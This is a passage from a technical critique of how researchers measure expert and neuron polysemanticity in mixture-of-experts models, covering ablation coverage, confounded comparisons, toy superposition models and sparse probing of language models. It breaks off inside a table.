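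One reason to expect coverage to fall as layers grow is that each expert handles fewer images. If 32 experts share 50,000 test images equally, each handles about 1,560. With 1,024 experts, each handles about 49. Suppose that removing an expert causes an error on one in every 100 images it handles. Practically every expert in the small layer would then change accuracy, but only about 39% of those in the large layer would, even though the effect per image is the same. It is unclear how far this applies to the real layers, because training may give each expert in a large layer a bigger effect on the images it handles.

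#### Comparing routers

Coverage could also affect the finding that entmax produces more monosemantic experts than softmax. With softmax, removing almost any expert slightly changes the model's outputs across the whole test set and may change the prediction for at least one image. With entmax, an expert may have no weight on any test image, so removing it can't change any of the outputs.

Suppose two layers each have 1,024 experts, 100 of which are specialists with a score of 0.50. In the softmax layer, removing any one of the other 924 experts makes the model classify one fewer image correctly, so they are all counted, each with a score of 0.975, and the average is 0.93. In the entmax layer, removing any of the other 924 has no effect, so only the specialists are counted and the average is 0.50. The entmax layer looks far more monosemantic, even though both layers have the same number of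 specialists with the same scores.

The same problem affects a comparison of layers with and without batch normalization, a rescaling step that Oldfield and colleagues apply before computing the router's final weights. They found that it made experts more monosemantic. But if it also changes how many experts affect accuracy, the averages with and without it cover different fractions of the experts in each layer.

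### Are idle experts a problem?

Oldfield and colleagues partly address this in their discussion of expert load. They argue that "dead" experts do little harm in their kind of layer, and write that "we would rather have too many experts than too few", as long as some individual experts do the computations of interest.

In their final layers for ImageNet, at a fixed rank of 512, each additional expert adds 1,280 parameters, including its part of the router. An expert with its own full weight matrix would add 769,000. The rank limits how varied an expert's matrix can be. If the total number of parameters is fixed, the rank has to shrink as experts are added, so even an idle expert reduces the capacity of the others. In a layer with as many parameters as an ordinary linear layer, the maximum rank is 165 with 512 experts and would be about 413 with 32.

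The reply is convincing if the aim is to find and edit some useful experts. Oldfield and colleagues trained a layer of 128 experts on CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs, and found that it often failed to recognize blond hair on men. They averaged the router's weights over training images of blond men, then raised the "blond" score of any image in proportion to how well the router's weights for that image matched the average. Accuracy on blond men rose from 41% to 85%, while accuracy over the whole test set fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. Experts with no weight on the training images of blond men don't affect the edit, so their number doesn't matter.

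Even for this purpose, the average score is a strange measure to report, because it doesn't show whether a layer has specialists. For example, two invented layers could both have complete coverage and an average of 0.90. One has 32 experts that all score 0.90. The other has 1,024, of which 100 score 0.20 and the rest about 0.98. Only the second has the specialists that the reply requires. The number of experts below some score would show this difference directly.

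The reply doesn't justify claims about the whole layer. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that adding experts makes individual experts increasingly responsible for a single class. This claim is about experts in general, so it matters which experts the average includes.

Counting only experts that change accuracy also fails if someone wants to delete an ability or show that a layer lacks one. In the tram example, deleting expert A would leave the model just as good at recognizing trams, because B remains. An expert that is idle on ImageNet's photographs may be active on drawings or medical scans. Oldfield and colleagues note that their measurements capture only what experts do on the test set.

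### Remedies and their costs

#### Reporting coverage and effect size

Reporting coverage takes little extra work for anyone who has removed every expert in turn, because they already have the data. It would help to give the number of experts at several levels of effect, such as any change in accuracy, a loss of at least 10% in some class, and a loss of at least half. Readers could then tell whether the average consists mostly of specialists or of experts whose removal changed the prediction for only one image.

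Some papers count the experts that receive no input. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that only 3 of a language model's 8,192 experts received none over 50 validation batches. Removing an unused expert can't change anything, so this count sets an upper limit on coverage. Coverage could be much lower, because an expert that is in use can still be replaceable.

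Coverage figures are comparable only if researchers use the same test images for each layer. They also don't reveal what the omitted experts do.

#### Using loss or output scores

A finer measure than accuracy would detect many of the omitted experts. The usual choice is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In the tram example, counting only the two classes in the table, removing A doesn't change the prediction, but it lowers the probability of "tram" from 99.9% to 95.3% and raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.049.

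However, part of that effect is a general loss of confidence, because removing A takes away 0.4 of the total weight and so shrinks the scores. If we scale the remaining weights back up to 1, "tram" leads by 5 points instead of 3, and its probability is 99.3%. So even in a final layer, where rescaling the weights doesn't change accuracy, it does change results based on loss.

Loss can also hide an effect when the model already gives its answer a probability near 100%. In its test on clock times, *What MoE Routing Controls* notes that this probability was 99.98% before any removal, which left little room for a drop. That is a lead of about 8.5 points in log-odds over all the alternatives combined, and cutting it by 2 points would still leave a probability of 99.85%. The lead has no such ceiling, so it is a better measure in these cases.

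Almost every expert will have some effect on any such measure, so coverage will be close to 100% but will no longer mean much. Researchers will need a control, such as removing a random expert, to decide which effects are large enough to interpret.

Measuring the change in the network's internal vectors instead brings another problem, because a large change there may have little effect on what the model predicts. Engmann and colleagues measured how far removing one expert moved a token's vector. In OLMoE, the shift was 41 times as large in the last layer as in the first, and removals in the last layer also damaged predictions the most. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shift grew by a comparable amount, but the effect on predictions was not similarly concentrated there.

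#### Removing groups

Researchers can find out what duplicate experts do only by removing them together, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Testing a layer of 1,024 experts takes 1,024 removals for single experts, 523,776 for pairs and about 178 million for groups of three, and each removal requires its own pass over the test images. They would therefore have to choose likely groups, such as experts with similar weight matrices or experts that the router tends to use for the same images.

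Removing all the omitted experts at once is a test that needs much less compute, with only one extra pass per layer. If accuracy stays the same, those experts aren't needed on the test set, and leaving them out of the average does no harm. If accuracy falls, they contribute jointly in a way that removing them one at a time can't detect. Any drop would also need to be compared with the effect of removing a random group of the same size.

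Studies of language models show why group effects are worth measuring. In OLMoE's last layer, Engmann and colleagues found that marked damage began when they removed the two experts with the highest weights, which lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 14%. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* switches off all the experts it has linked to a question at once, an average of 9 to 24 depending on the model and language. It gives each of these experts the lowest router score, so the router selects others in their place and the weights still add up as usual. This avoids the loss of total weight that complicates the tram example, but it measures something slightly different, which is how well the replacements do the job.

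A group's score also gives little information about its individual members. If removing two experts together lowers the model's accuracy on trams and teapots, each expert may serve both classes or only one. If one of A and B served only trams and the other only teapots, with no backup, removing either alone would have affected its class. Neither removal did, so A and B each serve both classes.

#### Scoring by what the router sends

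When experts still show no effect, researchers can look instead at the inputs they receive. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) uses inputs to assign experts to the classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The model divides each image into patches and routes them separately. An expert counts as active for an image if it receives at least a set number of patches, and it belongs to a class if it is active for at least 60% of that class's images. The paper repeats the analysis with minimums of 3, 5, 8, 12 and 16 patches and finds that the number of experts falls smoothly as the minimum rises, so the pattern does not depend on one particular cut-off.

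The paper uses these sets to test whether related classes share experts. Counting the classes assigned to each expert instead would give a rough measure of polysemanticity, with A and B each assigned to both trams and teapots. But an expert that receives mostly patches of sky might be assigned to dozens of classes, from airliners to lighthouses, even though a person would say it receives only one kind of input.

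The more serious problem is that such a score no longer measures what the network depends on. Statistics averaged over many inputs proved unreliable for this, and the router's weight for the specific token isn't much better. When Engmann and colleagues repeated their removal test with this weight, the higher-weighted expert reliably mattered more only in the last of the five OLMoE layers they tested, and in none of the tested layers of Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Even in that OLMoE layer, the average difference was small, at about 0.23 standard deviations. Routing scores for the omitted experts are therefore best reported separately, because averaging them with removal scores would mix the inputs some experts receive with the losses caused by removing others.

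## Does measured polysemanticity fall as the number of experts grows?

Two research groups report that some form of polysemanticity falls as the number of experts grows. Oldfield and colleagues studied image classifiers, and Chaudhari and colleagues studied small artificial models. In both studies, other properties of the layer changed along with the number of experts. Also, the score used for the image classifiers would fall even if the experts divided up the classes at random.

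### Image classifiers with 32 to 1,024 experts

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reports that mean class-level polysemanticity fell steadily as the number of experts grew from 32 to 1,024, in layers trained on top of both CLIP and DINO. It fell both in a final layer, whose outputs are the class scores, and in a penultimate layer, which is followed by a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) and an ordinary linear classifier. Experts in the penultimate layer don't produce class scores directly, so the trend isn't limited to experts that do.

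The paper plots the averages but doesn't give their values in its text or tables. Its bar charts of individual experts, which cover only those with a strong effect, show the same tendency. In larger layers, removing one of these experts often eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy on a few classes.

The trend also depends on the router. Oldfield and colleagues attribute entmax's lower scores in large layers to its sparse weights, since softmax can just as easily spread the weight evenly over all the experts. They also tested batch normalization across a range of layer sizes, and report that the layers with it were the ones whose experts became increasingly monosemantic as the layer grew. One plausible reason is that rescaling each expert's router score across a batch of images makes it harder for a single expert to score highest on every image.

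#### What else changed?

The paper gives a rank of 512 for the entmax comparison but no rank for the main result. In other experiments, Oldfield and colleagues lowered the rank until the layer had as many parameters as an ordinary linear layer. They can't have done this for the largest final layers, because the router has 768 parameters per expert, or 786,432 for 1,024 experts, while the whole linear layer has only 769,000.

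A fixed rank of 512 is therefore more likely. In that case, the final layer would have had about 947,000 parameters with 32 experts and 2.2 million with 1,024, and the router would account for 60% of the increase.

The experts in the largest layers also have less variety than their number suggests. Oldfield and colleagues build each expert's weight matrix from the same $R$ simple matrices,

$$W_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{rn}\,\mathbf v_r\mathbf w_r^{\top},$$

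where $R$ is the rank. All experts share the vectors $\mathbf v_r$ and $\mathbf w_r$, and only the coefficients $u_{rn}$ belong to expert $n$. With $R=512$, at most 512 of the 1,024 matrices can be linearly independent, and the rest are exact combinations of those.

The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the models in the graph, but a related design with nested levels of experts reached 73.8% with both 128 and 1,024 experts after one pass through the training data. Accuracy may therefore have stayed about the same in the main experiment too. The average amount of training data per expert fell as the number of experts grew. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so an even split would give each expert 40,000 images in the smallest layer and 1,250 in the largest.

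### How much of the fall is just counting?

Oldfield and colleagues expect polysemanticity to fall as the number of experts grows, partly because each expert can then handle a narrower set of concepts. With only a few experts, each must handle several unrelated concepts for the group to cover them all.

We can work out how far counting alone would lower the score. Suppose a router splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes evenly and at random among $N$ experts, and the model can't recognize a class at all without its expert. Removing an expert then wipes out $1000/N$ classes, and its class-level polysemanticity is

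$$p=\sqrt{\frac{1000}{N}-1}.$$

The table below gives the result for several layer sizes. It also covers weaker experts, whose removal lowers the accuracy of each of their classes by only half or a fifth. All the scores are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Experts | Classes per expert | Score if each class loses 100% | Score if each loses 50% | Score if each loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
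| 32 | 31.3 | 5.50 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 15.6 | 3.82 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 128 | 7.8 | 2.61 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 3.9 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 512 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The score falls steadily in all three columns, even though each expert's classes have nothing in common with one another. We should therefore expect a steady fall from any layer whose experts divide the classes between them, whether or not the division makes sense to a person.

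The average would still fall if the router assigned each class to a random expert instead of splitting the classes evenly. It would go from 5.5 with 32 experts to 1.6 with 256 and 0.47 with 1,024. In the largest layer, about 38% of the experts would get no class and so drop out of the average.

#### A layer with no specialists

The score would fall somewhat even if the experts didn't divide the classes at all. Suppose every expert contributes equally to every class, so that removing one costs each class $1/N$ of its accuracy. The score is then

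$$p=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac1N\right)^2+\frac{999}{N^2}},$$

which is 1.38 for 32 experts and 1.00 for 1,024.

However, the score in this case levels off at 1. An average well below 1 in a large layer would therefore be evidence that individual experts strongly affect a few classes. The bar charts suggest that at least some of Oldfield and colleagues' experts do. This supports their claim that experts become increasingly responsible for single classes, although the claim would also be true if the split were random.

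#### What would show meaningful groups?

As the example of the three bus classes showed, class-level polysemanticity does not measure whether an expert's classes are related. Shuffling the class names would not change any score in the layer, so even a much steeper fall than the one in the table would not be evidence that experts group related classes together.

A better test would measure how closely related each expert's classes are, then repeat the measurement with the class names shuffled and compare the two. For example, we could sort the 1,000 classes into ten broad groups of 100. Four randomly chosen classes would all come from the same group only about once in a thousand times. If a substantial share of the experts that affect four classes had all four in the same group, the router would clearly not be dividing the classes at random.

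The images that the router sent to each expert in the 256-expert layer give some reason to expect this, but the test would use the losses from removing each one. The difference vectors already contain those losses, so the test wouldn't require new training or ablations.

It could also help to train a control layer in which the router uses the labels to send each class to a randomly chosen expert and the experts train as usual. Comparing its polysemanticity scores with those of an ordinary layer of the same size would show how much the learned router contributes beyond the effect of the number of experts.

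#### More experts than classes

The trend should reverse once there are more experts than classes. If 2,000 experts shared 1,000 classes evenly, each would be responsible for half of one class and score 0.5. With 4,000 experts, each would be responsible for a quarter of one class and score 0.75, so it would look more polysemantic even though its job was narrower.

Oldfield and colleagues trained a layer with 2,048 experts and showed some hand-picked examples. The images with the highest weights for one expert often show animals on laptops, and those for another show animals eating corn. A person would probably call both experts monosemantic. But each theme spans several ImageNet classes, so removing either expert might make the model misclassify one or two more images in each of several classes, which would give that expert a score close to 1.

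The range from 32 to 1,024 experts therefore ends almost exactly where an even split would give the lowest possible score. Researchers could check how much this matters by repeating the experiment on a dataset with 100 classes. If the score reached its minimum near 100 experts, the number of classes would explain much of the trend.

### Counting features in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues used artificial data in which every feature is known, so they didn't need class labels. They adapted a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model must compress the list into fewer dimensions and then recover it.

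In the version with experts, a router selects $k$ of $E$ experts for each input. Each selected expert computes a hidden vector of width $m$ and tries to recover the whole input from it:

$$\mathbf h=W\mathbf x,\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf h+\mathbf b).$$

The model's output is the weighted sum of these attempts. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that the expert uses for feature $i$. If the column's length is about 1, the expert represents the feature fully, and if its length is 0, the expert does not represent it.

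#### Feature dimensionality

For feature $i$ in one expert, feature dimensionality (the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets) is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature $i$ itself, so $D_i$ is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. It falls as the overlap grows, and it is 0 for a feature that the expert hasn't learned.

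In the simplest case of overlap, two features point in opposite directions in a single dimension, with $W_1=1$ and $W_2=-1$. Each feature has dimensionality $1/(1+1)=0.5$.

The ReLU removes the error when only one of the two features is present, but not when both are. If the first has the value 0.8 and the second 0.5, the hidden value is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, and the model recovers 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second. If the features occur independently, both are present in 1% of inputs when each is present in 10%, and in 25% when each is present in half.

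The dimensionalities of the opposite pair add up to 1, the number of dimensions available. The first section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, have a dimensionality of 2/3 each, which adds up to 2. A model's capacity is the sum of its features' dimensionalities. Chaudhari and colleagues found that capacity was close to the total number of dimensions in both their dense models and their mixtures. They expected this of models that pack features efficiently, based on work by Elhage, Scherlis and others.

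Capacity alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model, which differ in how many features share it. In one example with 20 features, a dense model of width 6 represented ten of them, and a mixture of three experts of width 2 represented eight. If both used their six dimensions fully, each represented feature got an average of 0.6 of a dimension in the dense model and 0.75 in the mixture.

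The router also limits interference to features that share an expert, whereas any two features can interfere in the dense model.

#### Features per dimension

To compare larger models, Chaudhari and colleagues estimate the number of features per dimension. The squared lengths of all the directions in $W$ add up to $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, which roughly counts the features because each fully represented one adds about 1. Dividing by the width $m$ gives the features per dimension. The opposite pair scores 2, and any value above 1 implies superposition. For a mixture, they average over experts:

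$$\frac1k\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}.$$

The main comparison used 100 equally important features and four models, each with a total width of 20.

| Model | Experts used per input | Active share | Parameters, with router and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 20 | – | – | 2,100 |
| 4 experts of width 5 | 1 | 25% | 2,800 |
| 10 experts of width 2 | 2 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 20 experts of width 1 | 5 | 25% | 6,000 |

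The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that features become more monosemantic with more experts, by which they mean that the features are in less superposition.

The paper describes the models as having equal total parameters, but this is true only of the matrices $W$. Each expert also has 100 biases and needs 100 router weights. The last column of the table includes these, based on the paper's definitions. By that count, the model with 20 experts has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one.

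The formula for mixtures also raises a question about what $p_e$ means. The paper describes it both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as that expert's average weight after routing. These are the same when $k=1$, but when $k$ is larger, the probabilities add up to $k$ while the weights add up to 1.

If every expert has exactly one feature per dimension, the mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts all score 1 with probabilities, but score 1, 0.5 and 0.2 with average weights. Average weights would therefore produce a fall even though the features are arranged equally well in all three. Chaudhari and colleagues say that mixtures tend to stop at about one feature per dimension, which fits probabilities better. Still, the comparison between the three mixtures depends on whether they used probabilities or average weights.

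#### The cost in accuracy

The dense model recovered its inputs more accurately than any of the mixtures at every level of feature sparsity; its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. The paper concludes that the losses are comparable and argues that interpretability need not reduce capability. The results only partly support this, because the models with less superposition were also somewhat worse at the task.

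A dense model has an advantage here because it uses all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixtures use only four or five. If each feature is present 10% of the time, an input contains ten features on average, and a single expert of width 5 can't give each of them its own dimension.

The narrowing gap is harder to interpret. It could mean that more experts let a model have both low superposition and low loss. It could also come from the extra biases and the larger router, or from the larger number of experts that process each input.

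#### Gradual changes instead of sudden ones

In dense toy models, a small change in the data can cause a sudden change in how the model treats a feature. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether this also happens in mixture-of-experts models. They used tiny models with two or three features and varied how often features were absent and the relative importance of the last feature. For each setting, they trained ten models, kept the one with the lowest loss, and recorded whether it ignored the last feature, gave it its own dimension or put it in superposition.

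The dense models had sharp boundaries between these outcomes. With two or three experts, the boundaries mostly disappeared, and the treatment of the last feature changed more gradually. One expert usually became more monosemantic and specialized in the most important feature. When features were absent roughly 48% to 70% of the time, several of the mixtures gave inconsistent results, with neighbouring settings leading to different outcomes. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that monosemantic and polysemantic arrangements have similar losses in this range, so training doesn't reliably produce one or the other.

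The effect of adding experts thus depends on how sparse the data's features are, and nobody knows how sparse they are in natural text or images. Chaudhari and colleagues list this uncertainty as a limitation of their study, along with their simple routing and their assumption that features are independent.

These tests also kept the width of each expert fixed, so the total width grew with the number of experts. For example, three experts of width 2 have six dimensions in total for three features. Some of the reduction in superposition may come from these extra dimensions.

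#### Most experts held one clean feature or none

Less superposition doesn't mean that experts are monosemantic. In another test, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of width 10, for a total of 1,000 experts. They counted how many features each expert represented monosemantically, first with a standard random initialization and then with a router that initially assigned a set of features to each expert.

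| Monosemantic features in the expert | Random initialization | Router with assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

With random initialization, 461 of the experts had no monosemantic features. The average expert had 0.7 monosemantic features, even though it had ten dimensions. Each model had 100 dimensions in total, enough to give every feature its own, but only about seven features per model were monosemantic within an expert.

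The likely reason is that the router sends each input to a single expert, which has to recover every feature in that input without the extra dimensions in other experts. An expert can't specialize in ten features and ignore the other 90 if the two groups often occur together.

The monosemantic features did affect routing. When a randomly initialized expert had one such feature, the router sent it 9.6% of all inputs, 18% of the inputs that contained the feature, and 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature. Chaudhari and colleagues propose calling an expert specialized if it represents some features cleanly and receives the inputs that contain them.

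Assigning features to experts at the start raised the average from 0.7 to 1.0. The number of experts was always ten, so it can't explain this difference. A comparison between layers of different sizes could easily show a similar difference if their routers started out differently.

### Can the number of experts be isolated?

The three comparisons below changed different properties of the model, and none of them changed only the number of experts.

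| Comparison | Number of experts | Active share | Width or rank of each expert | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 32 → 1,024 | Varies with the image | Probably fixed at rank 512 | Probably rose from 0.9 to 2.2 million |
| Toy mixtures of equal total width | 4 → 20 | 20% to 25% | Fell from 5 to 1 | Rose from 2,800 to 6,000 |
| Tiny models with one active expert | 1 → 2 or 3 | Fell from 100% to 50% or 33% | Fixed | Rose |

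Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the active share best characterizes mixtures, and that a smaller share makes a model more monosemantic. But the share was nearly the same in their mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts, so it can't explain why superposition fell between them. In the tiny models, the share fell while the number of experts and the total width rose, so any of the three could be responsible.

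Expert width may matter a good deal. In an expert of width 1, any two features must point in the same direction or in opposite ones, so they always interfere as much as possible. In a layer of width 20, two random directions have an average squared inner product of only 0.05. Superposition therefore causes much more interference in narrow experts, which might make it less common there regardless of how many experts the model has.

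These properties can't all vary independently. The total width is the number of experts times the width of each, so adding experts changes either the total or the individual width. But the active share can vary alone. A researcher could train mixtures of ten experts of width 2 and let the router select one, two, five or all ten of them. The models would have the same number of parameters and differ only in the active share and, with it, the amount of computation. Repeating this with 20 and 40 experts of the same width would show whether the number of experts matters at a given share.

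The nested layers in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* would allow a nearly clean test of how the number of experts affects polysemanticity in image classifiers. These layers choose an expert in several steps, so 128 groups with three further two-way choices give 1,024 experts. Going from 128 to 1,024 experts added only 0.7% more parameters and left accuracy at 73.8%. However, the paper doesn't report class-level polysemanticity for these layers. The experts within a group also start as exact copies, so training has to make them differ before they can specialize.

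Like *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) uses experts that begin as copies. Its method adds experts during the first tenth of training by duplicating existing ones. Because a copy and its original begin with nearly identical weights and router settings, they may go on doing the same job, so the method includes an extra training term to discourage this. If that term is necessary, having more experts doesn't by itself ensure a finer division of labour.

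#### Theory on the number of active experts

Some theoretical work distinguishes the number of active experts from the total number. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study how accurately one can infer what each expert computes from the combined output of a simple mixture. This is difficult when experts that are active together make similar predictions, because an error in estimating one expert's function can cancel an error in estimating another's.

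They prove upper bounds on the error in terms of $\Delta$, the smallest difference between any two experts' functions. In a dense mixture of $N$ experts, the bound grows in proportion to $\Delta^{-(2N-2)}$. If only $K \ge 2$ experts are active for each input, the exponent becomes $-(2K-2)$. For eight experts with $\Delta=0.5$, the factor is 16,384 when all of them are active and 4 when two are. With a single active expert, the bound doesn't have this factor.

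In these bounds, the exponent depends on the number of active experts, not on the share of experts that are active. Using two of eight experts gives the same exponent as using two of 64. That is a reason to vary the number of active experts and the total number separately in experiments.

The theory doesn't directly predict polysemanticity, because an expert whose function is easy to recover could still serve many concepts. The bounds for sparse mixtures also apply to an expert only on inputs for which it is active. Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that their exponents are the best possible, and other constants in the bounds differ between dense and sparse mixtures, so the factors of 16,384 and 4 can't be used to calculate actual errors.

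#### How many experts would remove superposition?

Chaudhari and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that enough experts could eliminate superposition. Suppose no input contains more than $a$ features. We could then build one expert for every possible set of $a$ features and give each feature in the set its own dimension. The router would pick an expert whose set includes all the input's features, so no two features would interfere.

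For $n$ features with at most $a$ per input, the number of experts required is $\binom{n}{a}$, which grows fast. It is 190 for 20 features with at most two per input, and about 17 trillion for 100 features with at most ten. The argument shows that a mixture can avoid superposition, but not that going from 32 experts to 1,024 should nearly eliminate it in a realistic model.

The construction would also give different results for neurons and experts. In the case with 190 experts, every neuron could be perfectly monosemantic, while every expert would serve two possibly unrelated features and each feature would appear in 19 experts. A score based on neurons would therefore be ideal. Removing one expert, however, would damage both of its features, but only on inputs that contain both, or on inputs that contain just one if the router sends them to that expert.

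In trained language models, Herbst and colleagues found that probes of single neurons work better in mixtures of experts than in dense models. This is evidence about the neurons inside experts, but it doesn't show whether a whole expert specializes in one concept.

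## Are neurons inside language-model experts less polysemantic than neurons in dense models?

Herbst and colleagues report that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as routing becomes sparser. In their tests, a single neuron inside an expert could often detect a concept about as well as many neurons together, while dense models more often needed several. This fits the toy models, in which mixture-of-experts models had less superposition. But the single-neuron scores are for the best neuron found for each of 58 concepts, which tells us little about typical neurons, and the mixture-of-experts models had far more neurons to choose from.

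### Detecting a concept from k neurons

Herbst and colleagues applied the k-sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues in these steps:

1. Collect tokens that have the concept and tokens that don't, and record every neuron's activation on each.
2. For each neuron $j$, compute the difference between its mean activation on the two sets,
$$a_j=\big|\,\mathbb E[h_j\mid y=1]-\mathbb E[h_j\mid y=0]\,\big|,$$
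where $y$ is 1 if the token has the concept.
3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences.
4. On part of the data, fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those $k$ activations into a probability that the concept is present.
5. Compute the F1 score on the remaining tokens, and repeat for other values of $k$.

If F1 is 0.95 with one neuron and 0.96 with 64, one neuron carries nearly all the information the probe can use to detect the concept. If F1 is 0.70 with one neuron and 0.96 with 64, the information is spread over several neurons.

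The ranking in step 2 can pick the wrong neuron because it ignores how much activations vary. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on tokens with the concept and 8 on the rest, but often strays from those averages by 5. Another averages 1 on tokens with the concept and 0 on the rest, and hardly varies. The first neuron ranks higher, although the second is a much better detector. Gurnee and colleagues also used a slower method that provably finds the best set of neurons for small $k$, so that they wouldn't mistake a ranking error for a flaw in the representation.

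### What does success with one neuron show?

A high F1 at $k=1$ shows that some neuron separates the tested tokens with the concept from those without it, but that neuron may also respond to other things.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its parts. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

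Balanced test sets make it easy to miss that a neuron also fires on unrelated tokens. Suppose a concept occurs in 0.1% of tokens in ordinary text, and a neuron fires on all of them and also on an unrelated 1% of tokens. In a test set with 2,500 examples of the concept and 2,500 random other tokens, the neuron would fire on about 25 of the random tokens, so its F1 would be 0.995. But in ordinary text, about 91% of its activations would be unrelated to the concept.

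Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case of this. A neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron may well be monosemantic for a broader concept than the one they tested.

A low score at $k=1$ is ambiguous too. A model might have separate neurons for footballers and tennis players, and so need several neurons to detect "athlete" even if each is monosemantic. Or it might represent a living female footballer by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "football". Gurnee and colleagues point out that larger models may also split a broad concept such as "all capitals" into abbreviations, constants in code and shouted text, which would lower the best single neuron's score.

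For these reasons, they followed up their probes with other tests. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one apparent French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. Even for these neurons, they say proving monosemanticity is extremely difficult, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

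### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues probed six dense language models and six mixture-of-experts models. The concepts they probed for were 16 parts of speech, 12 from LaTeX typesetting (such as superscripts), 20 from computer code (such as loops and function definitions) and 10 from general text (such as words in capitals). They used regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns of characters, to find examples of every concept except the parts of speech.

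For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. In the mixtures, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to the expert they were testing. They trained each probe on 75% of the tokens and tested it on the other 25%, for seven values of $k$ from 1 to 64. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the mixtures, and reported the score of the best layer for the dense models and of the best expert in the best layer for the mixtures.

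The mixtures did better than the dense models at every stage of this comparison, in all four categories, and on nearly every concept. They often had near-perfect F1 scores at $k=1$, where their lead was largest. Their scores also varied less between concepts.

The paper shows the scores only in graphs. In the main comparisons, the scale for the average scores is labelled from 0.80 to 1.00, so a single neuron in a dense model was usually a fairly good detector too.

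#### The OLMo comparison

Herbst and colleagues mostly compare models with a similar number of active parameters (those used for each token). A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters in total, which might explain its better scores. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger dense models do, on average, represent concepts with fewer neurons, although the number changed little with size for parts of speech and compound words.

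To control for capacity, Herbst and colleagues compared three models from the OLMo family. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters in total and uses about 1 billion per token, significantly outperformed both OLMo-1B and the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. The researchers consider this strong evidence that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the main cause.

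The result counts against the simplest explanation, that any model with 7 billion parameters would have equally clean neurons. But the two 7-billion-parameter models have different numbers of neurons. According to the configurations in the paper's appendix, OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 352,000. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or about 1.05 million. OLMo-1B has about 131,000, the same number that OLMoE uses for each token.

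### Picking the best of thousands

A mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons than a dense model, so it is more likely to contain one that happens to match any given concept. Such a neuron is useful for detecting that concept. But the scores at $k=1$ describe at most 58 of OLMoE's million neurons, and they could be high even if nearly all the others were as polysemantic as neurons in a dense model.

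The selection also depends on the number of layers and experts, because at $k=1$ the method picks one neuron from each dense layer or each expert. It therefore tests 32 neurons per concept in OLMo-7B and 1,024 in OLMoE. If the ranking picks a noisy neuron in a dense layer, the layer's better neurons are never tested. Larger values of $k$ probably include them, so this weakness in the ranking would produce the pattern Herbst and colleagues observed, in which the mixtures' lead is largest at $k=1$.

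#### The same data for choosing and reporting

The best expert may also have scored highest partly by luck. The paper describes only two sets of tokens, one for training the probes and one for testing them, so the test tokens seem to have been used both to choose the best layer or expert and to report its score. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of scores and the noise in each.

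Mixtures are worse off on both counts. They have more probes, and each probe has fewer test tokens, because an expert receives only some of the 5,000. To see how large the effect could be, suppose every probe in every model would be right 85% of the time on unlimited data. The last column of the table gives the typical best accuracy that would result from luck alone. It is a hand calculation that assumes independent errors and an even spread of tokens over experts. (With balanced classes, accuracy and F1 are usually close.)

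| Model | Neurons, in millions | Probes per concept at each $k$ | Average test tokens per probe | Best score from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 0.35 | 32 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
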